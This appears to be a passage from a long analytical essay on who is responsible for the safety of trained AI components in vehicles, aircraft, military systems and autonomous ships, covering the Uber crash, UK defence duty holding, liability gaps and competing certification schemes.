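The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of supervisors and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The criminal case was narrower because prosecutors declined to charge Uber. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and that with only one person in the car a crash was just a matter of time.

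The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person's position in this sort of system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest a failure takes the blame, regardless of how much they could control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The legal equivalent is a "liability sink", a term researchers use mainly for doctors who work with AI. If a doctor accepts a bad recommendation, the patient may find it much easier to sue the doctor than the developer, so the liability falls on the doctor.

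Vasquez is an imperfect example of either, because she could have watched the road. But she could not turn Volvo's braking back on, make the software alert her earlier or put a second person in the passenger seat. A supervisor who watched attentively and still reacted too late would have been a much better example, and might well have faced the same public anger.

Blaming the supervisor can also give the impression that someone is responsible for a system's safety when nobody is able to ensure it. Kroll and colleagues argue that many approaches to AI safety leave front-line developers and users to notice and control risks. Users who lack the time or information to do this cannot meet that responsibility.

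### Can the machine be a better partner?

Pritchett, who heads Penn State's aerospace engineering department, made a similar complaint about aviation in a conference talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). Under American rules, a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safety of the flight. In her view, designers place few limits on what automation does and expect the pilot to spot subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations that pilots rarely practise.

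Pritchett wants designers to treat people and automation as an interdependent team. Before turbulence, one pilot often tells the other when they plan to slow down and why. She thinks automation should likewise announce what it is doing, explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can follow, and ask for help as it approaches its limits. She would also give automation more of the dull work, such as routine radio calls and system checks, while pilots do more of the flying. That would keep their skills fresh and replace some passive monitoring with active work.

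The hardest part is getting the machine to signal that it needs help, because a learned component cannot always detect its own errors. Pritchett acknowledges that interdependent systems are harder to design than independent ones. They are presumably also harder to certify, because engineers can no longer assess the machine's behaviour separately from the pilot's. Still, an imperfect signal would be much better than the 0.2 seconds' notice that Vasquez got.

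A more modest approach is to show the pilot how far to trust the system at a given moment. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, built a prototype display for small passenger aircraft in cities, where tall buildings can disrupt GPS. The system compares positions from GPS, a laser scanner and motion sensors, and the display shows all three on a map. A warning appears next to any sensor that seems unreliable, with a bar showing how severe the error is. If the pilot does not respond within five seconds, the system can switch to a better sensor itself.

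The system also learns which moderate errors the pilot wants to hear about, and colours the bar to show what it has learned. A pilot who finds alarms annoying could in effect train it to stop giving them, so the designers made it warn about every error above a safety threshold.

The tests used a scripted pilot, a program with fixed preferences. They show that the system can learn those preferences, but not that real pilots would notice more failures. The display rates sensors, and a neural network would need a different measure of reliability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes candidate measures for runway detection, such as estimates of the network's uncertainty and checks that its successive outputs are consistent.

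Even mathematical proofs about such teams can depend on optimistic assumptions about the pilot. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proved safety properties of an earlier version on the assumption that the pilot answers every warning about a sensor, and left late and missing answers for future work. Ganeriwala and colleagues later allowed the simulated pilot not to answer, and found a case in which the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor even though a reliable one was available. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, but these researchers wrote theirs down, tested what happened if it was false and published the result.

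### When supervision does help

Supervisors can still be useful. Pritchett said that something technical goes wrong on about 20% of normal commercial flights, and that pilots usually deal with it quietly. Accident statistics leave out these successes. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and more than 45% of those cases had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. Engineers could hardly have programmed a response to a problem that nobody had foreseen.

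Neogi and colleagues say that to intervene, pilots need awareness of the situation, time to respond and the necessary skill. A pilot considering a recommended cruising altitude has all three and can ignore bad advice. If the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, even an alert pilot may be unable to do anything. The runway system is in between, since the pilot can see the centreline and knows how to steer but may have very little time.

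Supervision is therefore most credible for errors that are easy to see, develop slowly and have limited consequences, or as a backup to safeguards that provide most of the protection. It is much less credible as the only safeguard against a catastrophe when the component is fairly unreliable. The supervisor should also have information that does not come from the component, such as a clear view of the road.

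Developers don't often check whether the supervisor's job is possible. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 safety projects on AI, robots and autonomous systems. Only one, on an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for studying the wider system of work that the technology would join. Aircraft manufacturers study how crews respond to failures, but according to Neogi and colleagues, the industry has no well-established guidance on how to validate assumptions about those responses in a safety assessment. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators asked the standards body SAE to address the problem, and one of its subcommittees has begun drafting reports on how human-factors specialists and safety engineers should work together.

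## Which responsibilities are left with nobody?

Trained components cause problems even in UK defence, which should be good at noticing when nobody has checked a safety-critical job. Since the Nimrod Review, it has appointed duty holders who are personally accountable for risks to life, first in military aviation and now across defence for certain dangerous activities. Most of the reasons for these problems would apply to any organisation that wanted to use a trained component.

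### How duty holding works

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) contains the current rules for duty holding. Duty holding applies where a military activity poses a foreseeable risk to life and the usual safety arrangements are inadequate, and wherever a regulation requires it. It adds to the ministry's legal duty of care as an employer.

The heads of the four main parts of defence, such as the Chief of the Defence Staff, are executive duty holders. They appoint senior duty holders, typically the chiefs of military commands such as the Navy. Below them are operating and delivery duty holders. Everyone below the top level receives a letter of appointment and must formally accept it. By contrast, the airlines that flew the 737 MAX never had a chance to accept or refuse Boeing's four-second assumption.

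Duty holders also get some power to go with the job. They have direct access to the duty holder above them, and they should control enough money, or at least have enough influence, to reduce the risk. If a risk is no longer tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, they can stop the activity or pass the problem upwards, in the last resort to the Secretary of State. (In combat, a duty holder may be unable to stop something that the operation depends on.)

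The Ministry of Defence's equipment agency, DE&S (2025), describes the duty holder as the individual accountable for "Operate Safely". Duty holders rely on evidence from the equipment and training authorities rather than inspecting the equipment or testing the crews themselves, so they can make good decisions only if the evidence from both is sound. The ministry requires an equipment supplier to tell the duty holder when the supplier fails to meet an agreed safety criterion.

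### Why neither authority can judge a trained model

Spayne and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails for a trained model because the model resembles both the machine and the crew. The equipment authority's usual software checks can't establish whether the model's decisions are good, and the training authority can't validate the data behind them because that requires data scientists.

Spayne and colleagues describe the result as an overlap between the two claims, but each authority could assume that the other had checked a decision, much as BAE and its customer did with the Nimrod's open hazards.

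The team based its argument on a comparison of existing assurance methods, and also interviewed people from defence and industry. It doesn't describe a case in which the two authorities tried to assess a trained weapon and failed. Part of the problem is just staffing, which either authority could address by hiring data scientists.

Hiring them would help less than it might seem, though. Take the imaginary warship AI that seals engineers inside a burning compartment. Data scientists could report that its training data included plenty of fires near fuel valves, but they couldn't say whether it was right to seal the engineers in. An experienced chief engineer could have an opinion about that decision, but wouldn't know what the same data would lead the model to do in the next fire. Somebody has to combine the two kinds of knowledge and sign for the result, and neither authority has that job.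 (Spayne and colleagues propose a third approval to cover it.)

The gap covers only the decisions made by the trained part. The ship's valves and pumps still need ordinary certification, and the people who maintain the system or step in during an emergency still need ordinary training.

### Seven duties between engineering and operations

Civilian industries have similar problems. These seven duties are particularly likely to have no holder, or to have one who can't carry them out:

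| Duty | Who had the nearest equivalent | Why that holder can't do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the training data | Engineers who approved written requirements | They can review a rule, but can't easily tell what rule a model will learn from thousands of examples |
| Judging the machine's decisions | Examiners and instructors who judged people | Their tests assume that the candidate learns as people do |
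| Enforcing the operational design domain | The pilot or driver | There may be no such person, or they may not know which conditions confuse the model |
| Detecting drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data | Crews and mechanics who reported faults | Nothing has visibly broken, and each person sees very few errors |
| Authorising a retrained model | The authority that approved design changes | Retraining can alter behaviour anywhere, and new versions may come faster than anyone can assess them |
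| Keeping supervisors ready | The operator's training department, helped by daily practice | The machine now does the daily practice |
| Answering for outside data services | The person who read the map or forecast and decided whether to trust it | The system may act on the data before anyone looks at it |

A well-run organisation may already have assigned several of these duties, and responsibility for the training data is a good one to check. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive on how the armed forces should develop and use AI, training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including rare things more often than they occur in reality. Getting this right may take both a sailor who knows that an unlit fishing boat is important and a data scientist who knows how many pictures of one a model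 needs.

Porter and colleagues suggested in 2018 that all parties, engineers and users alike, have some duty to provide a system with exemplary data. That is reasonable as ethics but hard to translate into specific jobs. Lacher and colleagues' advice about shared accountability applies here, so someone should break this shared duty into smaller ones. One party could collect pictures at night, another could check the labels, and a third could confirm that the data match the planned operation.

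Responsibility for judging the machine's decisions is harder to divide. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and could get past only by crossing a solid line, which breaks traffic law. If the car obeys the law and stops, the driver behind may not expect it and may run into it. A human driver makes this judgement on the spot and is responsible for it. For an automated car, somebody has to make the judgement in advance for every copy, or accept whatever the car has learned.

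Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, people with experience of city driving and perhaps lawyers work through such cases together, using simulations to find the difficult ones. They would adjust their judgements and their general principles until the two were consistent. This would probably produce better answers than leaving the matter to a programmer. A driving examiner has legal authority to pass or fail a candidate, but it isn't obvious who would have the authority to adopt the group's conclusions. Burton and colleagues would ideally like regulators to oversee the process, though they admit this would be a big change for most regulators.

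### The person who used to enforce the limits

Safety engineers have traditionally shown that a system is safe in a particular environment and relied on a human to keep it there. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a vehicle without a driver has to do this itself. It must refuse to set off in unsuitable conditions, and it must do something reasonably safe if heavy rain falls despite a sunny forecast.

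Somebody can at least write down rain as a limit. A model that saw few people in yellow clothing during training might not recognise that a construction worker in yellow is directing traffic, or even that the worker is a person. It might also treat the yellow tape around an accident as harmless plastic. Nobody listed yellow clothing as a limit, and the vehicle can't detect when it has crossed that limit.

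By 2023 the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of them led to an injury, but they delayed and distracted crews. Koopman and Widen note that a human driver who saw a huge fire a few blocks ahead might take another route to stay out of the way. Probably no car company recorded this as a safety function, because sensible drivers already did it. Removing the driver therefore also removes duties that nobody knew they had to reassign.

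Keeping a driver in the car doesn't solve the problem if the manufacturer relies on that driver too heavily. Koopman and Widen describe a driving automation system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The system was eventually recalled because of a pattern of crashes rather than a specific, reproducible fault. Across the crashes, it did not enforce its own operating limits or do enough to make drivers pay attention. Drivers were formally responsible for paying attention but, judging by the crashes, often didn't.

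Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all these mistakes too. But a careless driver is a different problem, because keeping clear of a fire engine is clearly the driver's job.

### Duties that appear after the system enters service

Drift is hard to notice from the cockpit. Suppose the runway network's dangerous errors increase from 1 in 10,000 landings to 2 in 10,000. A pilot who makes 300 landings a year would see one about every 33 years before the change and every 17 years after it. An airline with 200,000 landings a year would go from about 20 errors a year to 40, which is much easier to detect, but only if someone collects the records and knows which landings involved an error. The pilots' duty to report faults doesn't include this work.

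Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI about the risks AI would bring to the industry. One said that a manufacturer may research and test a conventional component for five years and then leave it alone unless something goes badly wrong, but worried that new AI versions would arrive before anybody had time to review how the previous one performed in real life. Another pointed out that each round of training could create hazards that earlier versions didn't have.

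Aviation does have someone to authorise a retrained model, at least formally. American and European regulators don't currently let models learn in flight, so a new version has to go through development and certification again. The interviewees worried about whether regulators could keep up, and whether a conventional approval would mean much for a system that changes so often. One doubted that it made sense to certify a system in advance if it was designed to evolve.

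The duty to keep supervisors ready can also go unassigned, because some of their training is informal. A new airline pilot learns a great deal by sitting next to a captain. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees pointed out that if airlines moved to a single pilot, a new pilot would need a captain's ability before being allowed in the cockpit. The airline's training department is responsible for courses and tests, but much of this apprenticeship is a by-product of having two seats. A designer who removes one seat also removes part of the training, though they are probably not responsible for training.

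Outside data can cause trouble even when the vehicle works as its engineers intended. In 2023, according to press reports that Koopman and Widen cite, a line of robotaxis stopped on a San Francisco street after crowds at a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. A phone company has no particular reason to know that losing its service could cause a traffic jam, so the taxi firm has to plan for outages.

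People can also come to rely on data that nobody approved for the purpose. An interviewee told Hayes and Skogstad that airlines ask pilots not to use some uncertified systems as their main source of information, but that pilots use them that way anyway because they are more attractive than the certified ones. The UK Ministry of Defence has a useful rule for outside services, which is that a duty holder must identify every organisation whose decisions could affect their ability to control the risk. The ministry calls these organisations "duty holder facing" and includes the department that provides IT. With a commercial supplier, though, the ministry would still have to write the safety duties into the contract.

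### Is it enough to name someone?

The Ministry of Defence's 2024 AI directive addresses some of these gaps. Under the directive, the behaviour of an AI system is not solely the responsibility of its operator or the duty holder. Those who govern the system's development and use must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of training data. Designers must examine which tasks go to people and which to the machine, and ensure that there is "no accountability gap".

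Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reported in 2025 that every major organisation in the ministry had done so. When a system moves from development into service, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

These are real improvements. A formal handover, for instance, might have exposed the unfinished work on the Nimrod. But the directive leaves the senior officer to decide which roles a project needs and to assign the duties, because the ministry thinks its projects vary too much for a standard list. The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. The September 2026 version of the ministry's ten principles of duty holding contains nothing specific to AI. That is unsurprising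 in a general policy, but it leaves duty holders to work out what evidence about a trained model would be good enough.

Experts also disagree about who should be responsible. Some of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees wanted to hold the designer responsible for an AI component, as for any other part of an aircraft. Others thought that pilots and controllers must keep "safety agency", even if they spend more time supervising. Hayes and Skogstad don't report how many people took each view, and a sample of ten, eight of them in Europe, can't show how common either view is in the industry. Still, the interviewees had worked for 31 years on average, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

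Both positions can leave a duty unassigned. A pilot cannot check the training data during a flight, and a designer cannot make an airline give its pilots regular practice. The sensible approach is presumably to give each of them the duties they can carry out, which requires someone to list the duties first.

### The responsibility gap and the liability gap

Philosophers usually ask instead whom to blame after an accident. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which, as Porter and colleagues quote him, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Blaming someone anyway would conflict with our sense of justice.

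The argument relies on control and foresight, two of the usual conditions for blame. With a trained system, the developer may have been unable to predict the particular decision, and the supervisor may have had no time to change it. Each then has a good excuse, even though both contributed to the accident. But developers can still deserve blame if they didn't know about a danger because they never bothered to test for it.

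The liability gap concerns who pays compensation. Burton and colleagues explain it using English law as it stood in 2019. If a delivery company's employee carelessly injures a pedestrian at work, the company normally has to pay compensation even if it chose and trained the employee well. This rule is called vicarious liability. It doesn't apply if a delivery robot makes the same mistake, because a robot is not a legal person and so cannot commit a legal wrong for which the company could be liable. The pedestrian would instead have to show that the company itself was careless, perhaps in how it selected or monitored the robot.

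Suing the manufacturer is possible but difficult. British product liability law did not require proof of fault, but it probably did not cover software supplied over the internet. A manufacturer could also avoid liability if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A negligence claim requires proof that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger. In 2018 Parliament made insurers pay people injured by automated cars, but the law did not cover people injured by other machines.

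The gap can also affect patients whose doctors use AI. If a doctor reasonably follows a machine's bad advice, the doctor hasn't been negligent, and the patient may receive no compensation.

Burton and colleagues worry that this rewards companies for replacing employees with machines, even if the machines are more dangerous. They propose a law that would treat an autonomous system as if it were a person, but only to make its user liable in roughly the same circumstances as an employer is for an employee.

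### Do these gaps matter?

One objection to Matthias is that people always made the important choices, such as selecting the data, releasing the model and deciding to use it on a public road. The Ministry of Defence broadly agrees, since its policy is that humans remain responsible for what AI does. The objection works well for assigning blame in cases like the Uber crash, in which the company had weakened several safeguards. It works less well when everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something nobody could have expected. Porter and colleagues point out that delegating a task to a person also leaves some gap, because the person may not do what you wanted, although they think autonomous systems widen it considerably.

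The objection doesn't establish who should have checked the data before the accident. If anything, it makes unassigned duties harder to excuse, because if there is always a human choice, an organisation could always have given someone the duty of making it carefully. Matthias may be right that some accidents will leave nobody to blame, but that doesn't mean nobody could have been watching for drift.

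The law of negligence probably gives companies some reason to work out who does what, because they don't want to pay damages. But a court has to decide what reasonable care would have involved, and compliance with recognised standards is an important part of the evidence. Burton and colleagues noted that autonomous systems had few such standards in 2019. If no company in an industry monitors its models for drift, an injured person will find it harder to argue that one of them was careless for not doing so.

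Their own proposal for vicarious liability would be better for victims, but it is still mainly about money. A company could pay compensation for every accident without appointing anybody to monitor the model, although it would have a stronger reason to do so.

Lacher and colleagues suggest that some ambiguity is tolerable in aviation, and this is the only one of these objections that is directly about duties. Vague duties may not matter much if a capable person will fill in for whoever is missing and investigators can work out afterwards what went wrong. Both conditions are less likely to hold for a trained component. There may no longer be an attentive person to fill in, and one of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees thought it almost impossible to trace a bad outcome from an AI back to what needs changing.

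When nobody is sure who should monitor a component, the consequences depend on what the component does. With a system that recommends cruising altitudes, the airline may waste some fuel before a pilot complains, but drift in the performance of a system that steers an airliner down the runway could go unnoticed until after an accident.

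## Should a system that makes its own decisions need a third kind of approval?

Under the Royal Navy's duty-holder system, neither the equipment authorities nor the training authorities have the job of judging a trained system's decisions. One remedy is to create that job, with its own approval. Other remedies are to license the machine as if it were a pilot, or to extend the certification that engineers already do.

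An uncrewed cargo ship crossing a busy strait is a good test of all three ideas. Suppose it has radar, cameras, a trained network that identifies other ships, and software that chooses a course. It must reach port, follow the rules of navigation and avoid collisions, and these aims sometimes conflict. A supervisor ashore can take over if the radio link is working.

### "Safe to operate itself safely"

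Spayne and colleagues call their third approval "safe to operate itself safely". It would add to the existing two and cover the vessel only while it was making its own decisions.

That condition matters because Spayne and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting that people can change. Their scale runs from manual and remote control through five degrees of automation. At the second degree, which includes cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, the two existing authorities can manage by working more closely together. At the fourth, the system runs in a largely unrestricted environment and people rarely override it, so it needs the third approval. The fifth has no override, and they consider it technologically impossible at present. The cargo vessel might be at the fourth degree in the strait and under remote control in harbour.

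The assessment has eight layers, which would apply to the vessel roughly as follows:

| Layer | What assessors examine | On the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Individual calculations, where practicable | Turning an image into the label "trawler" |
| Architecture | Ordinary hardware and software, by established methods | Processors and operating software |
| Platform | The whole system, and what it requires of people | The vessel and its shore crew |
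| System of systems | Everything it may interact with, intended or not | Ferries, yachts, other uncrewed vessels |
| Operating environment | Conditions, and live data that could improve training | Tides, fog and traffic in the strait |
| Data | Training data, outside data and simulators | Pictures of ships and their labels |
| Deployment | Behaviour in service | Records of close encounters |
| Real-world impact | Social, political and economic effects | Effects on local fishing |

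The computation layer is the least convincing. Spayne and colleagues say that complex systems typically contain billions of computations, and checking that each is correct would reveal little about whether the vessel can recognise a trawler. The outer layers are more useful because they bring in people and information that an equipment authority might never consider.

Assessors would consider every layer at each of six steps. The first is to settle the organisation's terminology, its main requirements and who will govern the project before it buys anything. The second is to map everything the system will interact with. The third is to assess the risks, including how controllable the vessel is during a handover of control and how well the supervisor understands the situation at that point. Spayne and colleagues suggest that a language model could work through the huge number of combinations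 of scenarios and conditions, although somebody would then have to check its output.

The fourth step is a go or no-go decision, which covers cost, feasibility and whether the function needs to be autonomous. For the cargo vessel, fixed rules and an attentive shore crew might be enough. The fifth step is monitoring during development and in service. The last step is disposal, which includes a plan for withdrawing the system in an emergency. The organisation would also remove sensitive material from the system's data and use the rest to train the replacement system.

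The vessel would enter service with only interim approval, for a specific environment. The monitors' findings would go back into the mapping step, and full approval would follow extensive use with a documented record of safe performance. The approver could withdraw it at any time. The 2024 paper doesn't specify how long the record must be or how many close encounters it could include, so two approvers could reasonably disagree about the same vessel.

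### The evidence behind the proposal

In a literature review, Spayne and colleagues compared ways of assuring machines in fields such as space, medicine and cars. Most of the twenty people they interviewed confused automation with autonomy, but all agreed that autonomy should be adjustable. The researchers also learned from some interviews that developers of autonomous ships and cars had made the expensive mistake of leaving out the controls and life support because they assumed nobody would ever need manual control. The developers later had to put these back or abandon their trials.

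This is good evidence that defence needs clearer ideas about autonomy, but much weaker evidence for these particular layers and steps, which the team adapted from existing methods. According to Cranfield University's *Bridging the assurance gap where human and machine certifications overlap*, the researchers refined the framework using the twenty interviews and were testing it in workshops before final publication. The project was due to end in June 2026. Cranfield University's *Contact Peter Spayne* lists no publication by him after the 2025 journal article. Workshops can show only whether the framework makes sense to the people who would use it. Someone would have to apply it to several vessels and see how they performed to find out whether it separates safe vessels from dangerous ones.

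Spayne, a former Royal Navy weapon engineer, now also runs a consultancy that helps organisations adopt AI and autonomy, according to Defence IQ's *Peter Spayne*. He therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but the 2024 paper is cautious about autonomy. Spayne and colleagues warn against creating a "cottage industry" of assurance where nobody needs it, and conclude that some systems will never qualify as safe to operate themselves safely. One reason is that nobody can guarantee how a trained system will respond to a new situation. Another is that validating the data and managing the risks can make an autonomous system far more expensive than the people it replaces. They consider it unviable for now to buy autonomous systems by default.

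### Licensing the machine

An authority grants a pilot's licence on limited evidence, and the licence permits certain kinds of flying. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) propose a similar licence for military machines in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. They wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, for the US Air Force's research laboratory. An authority would license a system for stated missions in stated environments. According to a short IDA summary, it would in some cases license only a particular combination of people and machine.

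An autonomous machine must carry out commands faithfully, as ordinary machines do, but it must also "dependably command itself", as Tate and colleagues put it. They propose that developers make explicit claims, such as that the system will not hit obstacles, and support each with evidence and an argument. This is much like a safety case but also covers matters such as security and how well the system does its job.

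Testers would score the system's behaviour using what Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. The grader can often work in hindsight, which is easier than deciding in advance. For example, it is easier to see that a vehicle has got stuck than to choose a good path over rough ground. For the cargo vessel, the key might include a minimum distance from other ships. But the vessel could then score well by forcing other ships to swerve, so the key would have to cover their movements too. Experienced mariners would need to help write the key.

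The licence would expand in stages. Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that has trouble in high winds. Its first licence might cover only light winds over flat terrain. The next ones might allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and the last might allow general use. The cargo vessel could similarly begin in open water by day, then add either darkness or heavy traffic, and eventually both.

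Learner drivers also begin with restrictions, but partly so that they can improve. An important objection to treating self-driving cars this way, reported by Fortune (2015), is that driving in good conditions does not make the car better in rough ones. A new captain learns from a quiet year at sea, but if the vessel's network doesn't learn in service, the year provides evidence about quiet conditions without changing the network.

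Licensing tests for people also assume some basic abilities. In the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle say that most driving tests examine vision, knowledge of the rules, and physical skill. They argue that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a test too, partly because each manufacturer's sensors, maps and software will perform differently. That is a good reason for a common examination, but it would also have to test machines on abilities that examiners assume in people, such as telling a trawler from an island, which no prospective ship's officer is asked to prove they can do.

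The machine's reasons for its decisions also matter. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid an accident. Similarly, if the cargo vessel gives a trawler plenty of room, it may have recognised the trawler's nets or mistaken the trawler for an island. An examiner can ask a human candidate to explain why they gave the trawler room.

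A University of Maryland dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, tried something close to this approach. When a commanding officer declares a naval pilot fully qualified, the officer is trusting that pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. The dissertation broke a pilot's task into basic requirements, defined an envelope for autonomous behaviour, and analysed flight tests of a system doing the task. The system succeeded under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This was one system doing one task, but it failed at what a pilot's qualification is supposed to guarantee.

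Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that licensing may also have an advantage in building trust, because familiar routines such as driving exams may do this better than technical checklists. They may well be right, but an exam could lead the public to trust a vessel even if the exam were easy.

### Extending ordinary certification

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) think that engineers must add to existing safety processes but see no need to replace them. They point out that driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have a good safety record. However, the railway keeps people off the tracks and controls the other trains, and the strait is open to anyone with a boat.

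Their method builds a safety case for the whole system in eight phases. For the cargo vessel, engineers would begin by defining the strait and the conditions in it. They would look for dangerous scenarios, such as a ferry turning unexpectedly, and work out how the vessel should stay safe, including in a storm or after losing its radio link. They would turn the results into requirements and show that the design meets them. Next they would trace the effects of failures, including the network missing an object. They would also have to plan for the vessel leaving its intended conditions, since fog can arrive mid-voyage and there is no crew to take over. The last phase is testing. For the trained parts, engineers would use AMLAS, the six-stage method of learning assurance.

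Two further analyses deal with judgement. The first covers errors in how the vessel perceives its surroundings, and the second covers decisions that would be bad even if its perception were perfect. For example, the vessel might mistake a trawler for a buoy, or it might recognise the trawler and still steer across its nets. A mariner with no knowledge of neural networks could help to find errors of the second kind. Spayne and colleagues are right that the usual software checks can't assess such decisions, but a safety case might still be able to.

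Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, apply a similar idea to a vessel like this one. The three are safety consultants, and Groom previously headed the Defence Maritime Regulator. They start from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, and a 2024 technical report that extends it to AI and divides AI into three classes. Engineers can assess class 1 with existing standards. Class 2 needs additional methods, and class 3 has no accepted method for reducing the risk enough.

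Barker and colleagues put their collision-avoidance system in class 2 because it doesn't learn in service and has radar as well as cameras. Their worked example covers the specification of the training data. Engineers would state which types of object, weather and location the data must include, write rules for labelling, and have independent people check a random sample of the labels. These checks are sensible, but they don't say how many images would be enough, and their example leaves out the choice of course.

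A vessel that kept learning at sea would probably be in class 3. Barker and colleagues would not let such a system perform a safety function by itself, which is close to Spayne and colleagues' conclusion that some systems will never qualify. But Barker and colleagues would also try to move it into a lower class by restricting what it can learn in service, having a simpler system check its decisions, or adding a safe fallback. They call their strategy "crawl, walk, run". The vessel starts with tight limits and strong outside protection, and the operator relaxes both as evidence accumulates. In practice this would be much like interim approval or a staged licence.

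Some in industry are already extending existing methods. At a naval conference in April 2026, an engineer from the defence company Thales was due to describe using AMLAS for trained camera systems, with stricter checks as human control decreases (UDT, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, 2026, programme entry). One weakness of the approach is that much of the guidance on safety cases concentrates on the design stage, as Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*. Spayne and colleagues' framework emphasises what happens in service more.

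### Who would sign?

The three approaches differ more in who approves the vessel than in the tests it would have to pass:

| Approach | What the signature covers | Who would sign | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third approval | Decisions the vessel makes while autonomous | A new specialist approver | Eight layers of checks, then a record of safe use |
| Machine licence | Competence at stated tasks in stated waters | A licensing authority | Scored tests and past operation |
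| Extended certification | The whole vessel, including its trained parts | The existing certifier | A larger safety case |

Spayne and colleagues' 2024 paper doesn't name an organisation to issue the third approval. Whoever signs it would need advice from data scientists and mariners, and enough authority to refuse approval for an expensive vessel that an admiral wanted.

It is unclear who would hold a machine licence. A licence gives a captain a reason to be careful, because losing it means losing a livelihood, but it gives a vessel no such reason. The developer or the operator would have to take on the duties that come with the licence, such as staying within its limits and reporting close encounters. One licence would also cover every vessel running the same software, so withdrawing it might stop an entire fleet.

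Extended certification has the simplest answer to who would grant the approval, because the certifier already exists. But a certifier staffed by engineers could end up deciding what counts as good seamanship, so it would have to hire mariners or give them a formal say.

Commercial shipping has chosen something close to this third kind of approval. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) states that the code supplements existing safety rules and that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when ashore. IMO's published contents list shows that the code includes a separate safety certificate for these ships and provides for provisional certificates.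 Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that each country has to design its own certificate. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030, after gaining experience with the voluntary one.

The cargo vessel's master would therefore answer for the vessel's decisions, perhaps without having time to change them. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a related contradiction in a late draft of the code, which defines autonomous ships as working without human intervention but also requires human oversight. Friedman also notes that the code does not apply to warships, so navies have to make their own arrangements. In October 2025 a British defence minister told Parliament that the Defence Maritime Regulator was preparing several options for more flexible regulation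 of naval autonomy, for consideration by April 2026 (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Navy*, 2025).

### Does a good record predict rare failures?

All three approaches rely to some extent on good performance in tests or in early service. Suppose the cargo vessel meets 20 ships a day, or 7,300 a year, and 1 in 10,000 of them is a fishing boat without lights. Suppose also that the vessel mishandles every such boat. An examination with 500 randomly chosen encounters would have only about a 5% chance of including an unlit boat.

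A year of interim approval is not much better. The vessel would meet 0.73 unlit boats on average, so it would have about a 48% chance (e^(−0.73)) of meeting none and keeping a perfect record. Ten vessels with the same software would meet 7.3 on average, and the chance of meeting none drops below 0.1%. But if the unlit boat gets out of the way nine times out of ten, the ten vessels would again have a 48% chance of a year without a collision. An approver who counted only collisions could easily grant full approval to a fleet that fails every time it meets an unlit boat. The approver would find the problem much sooner by counting close encounters.

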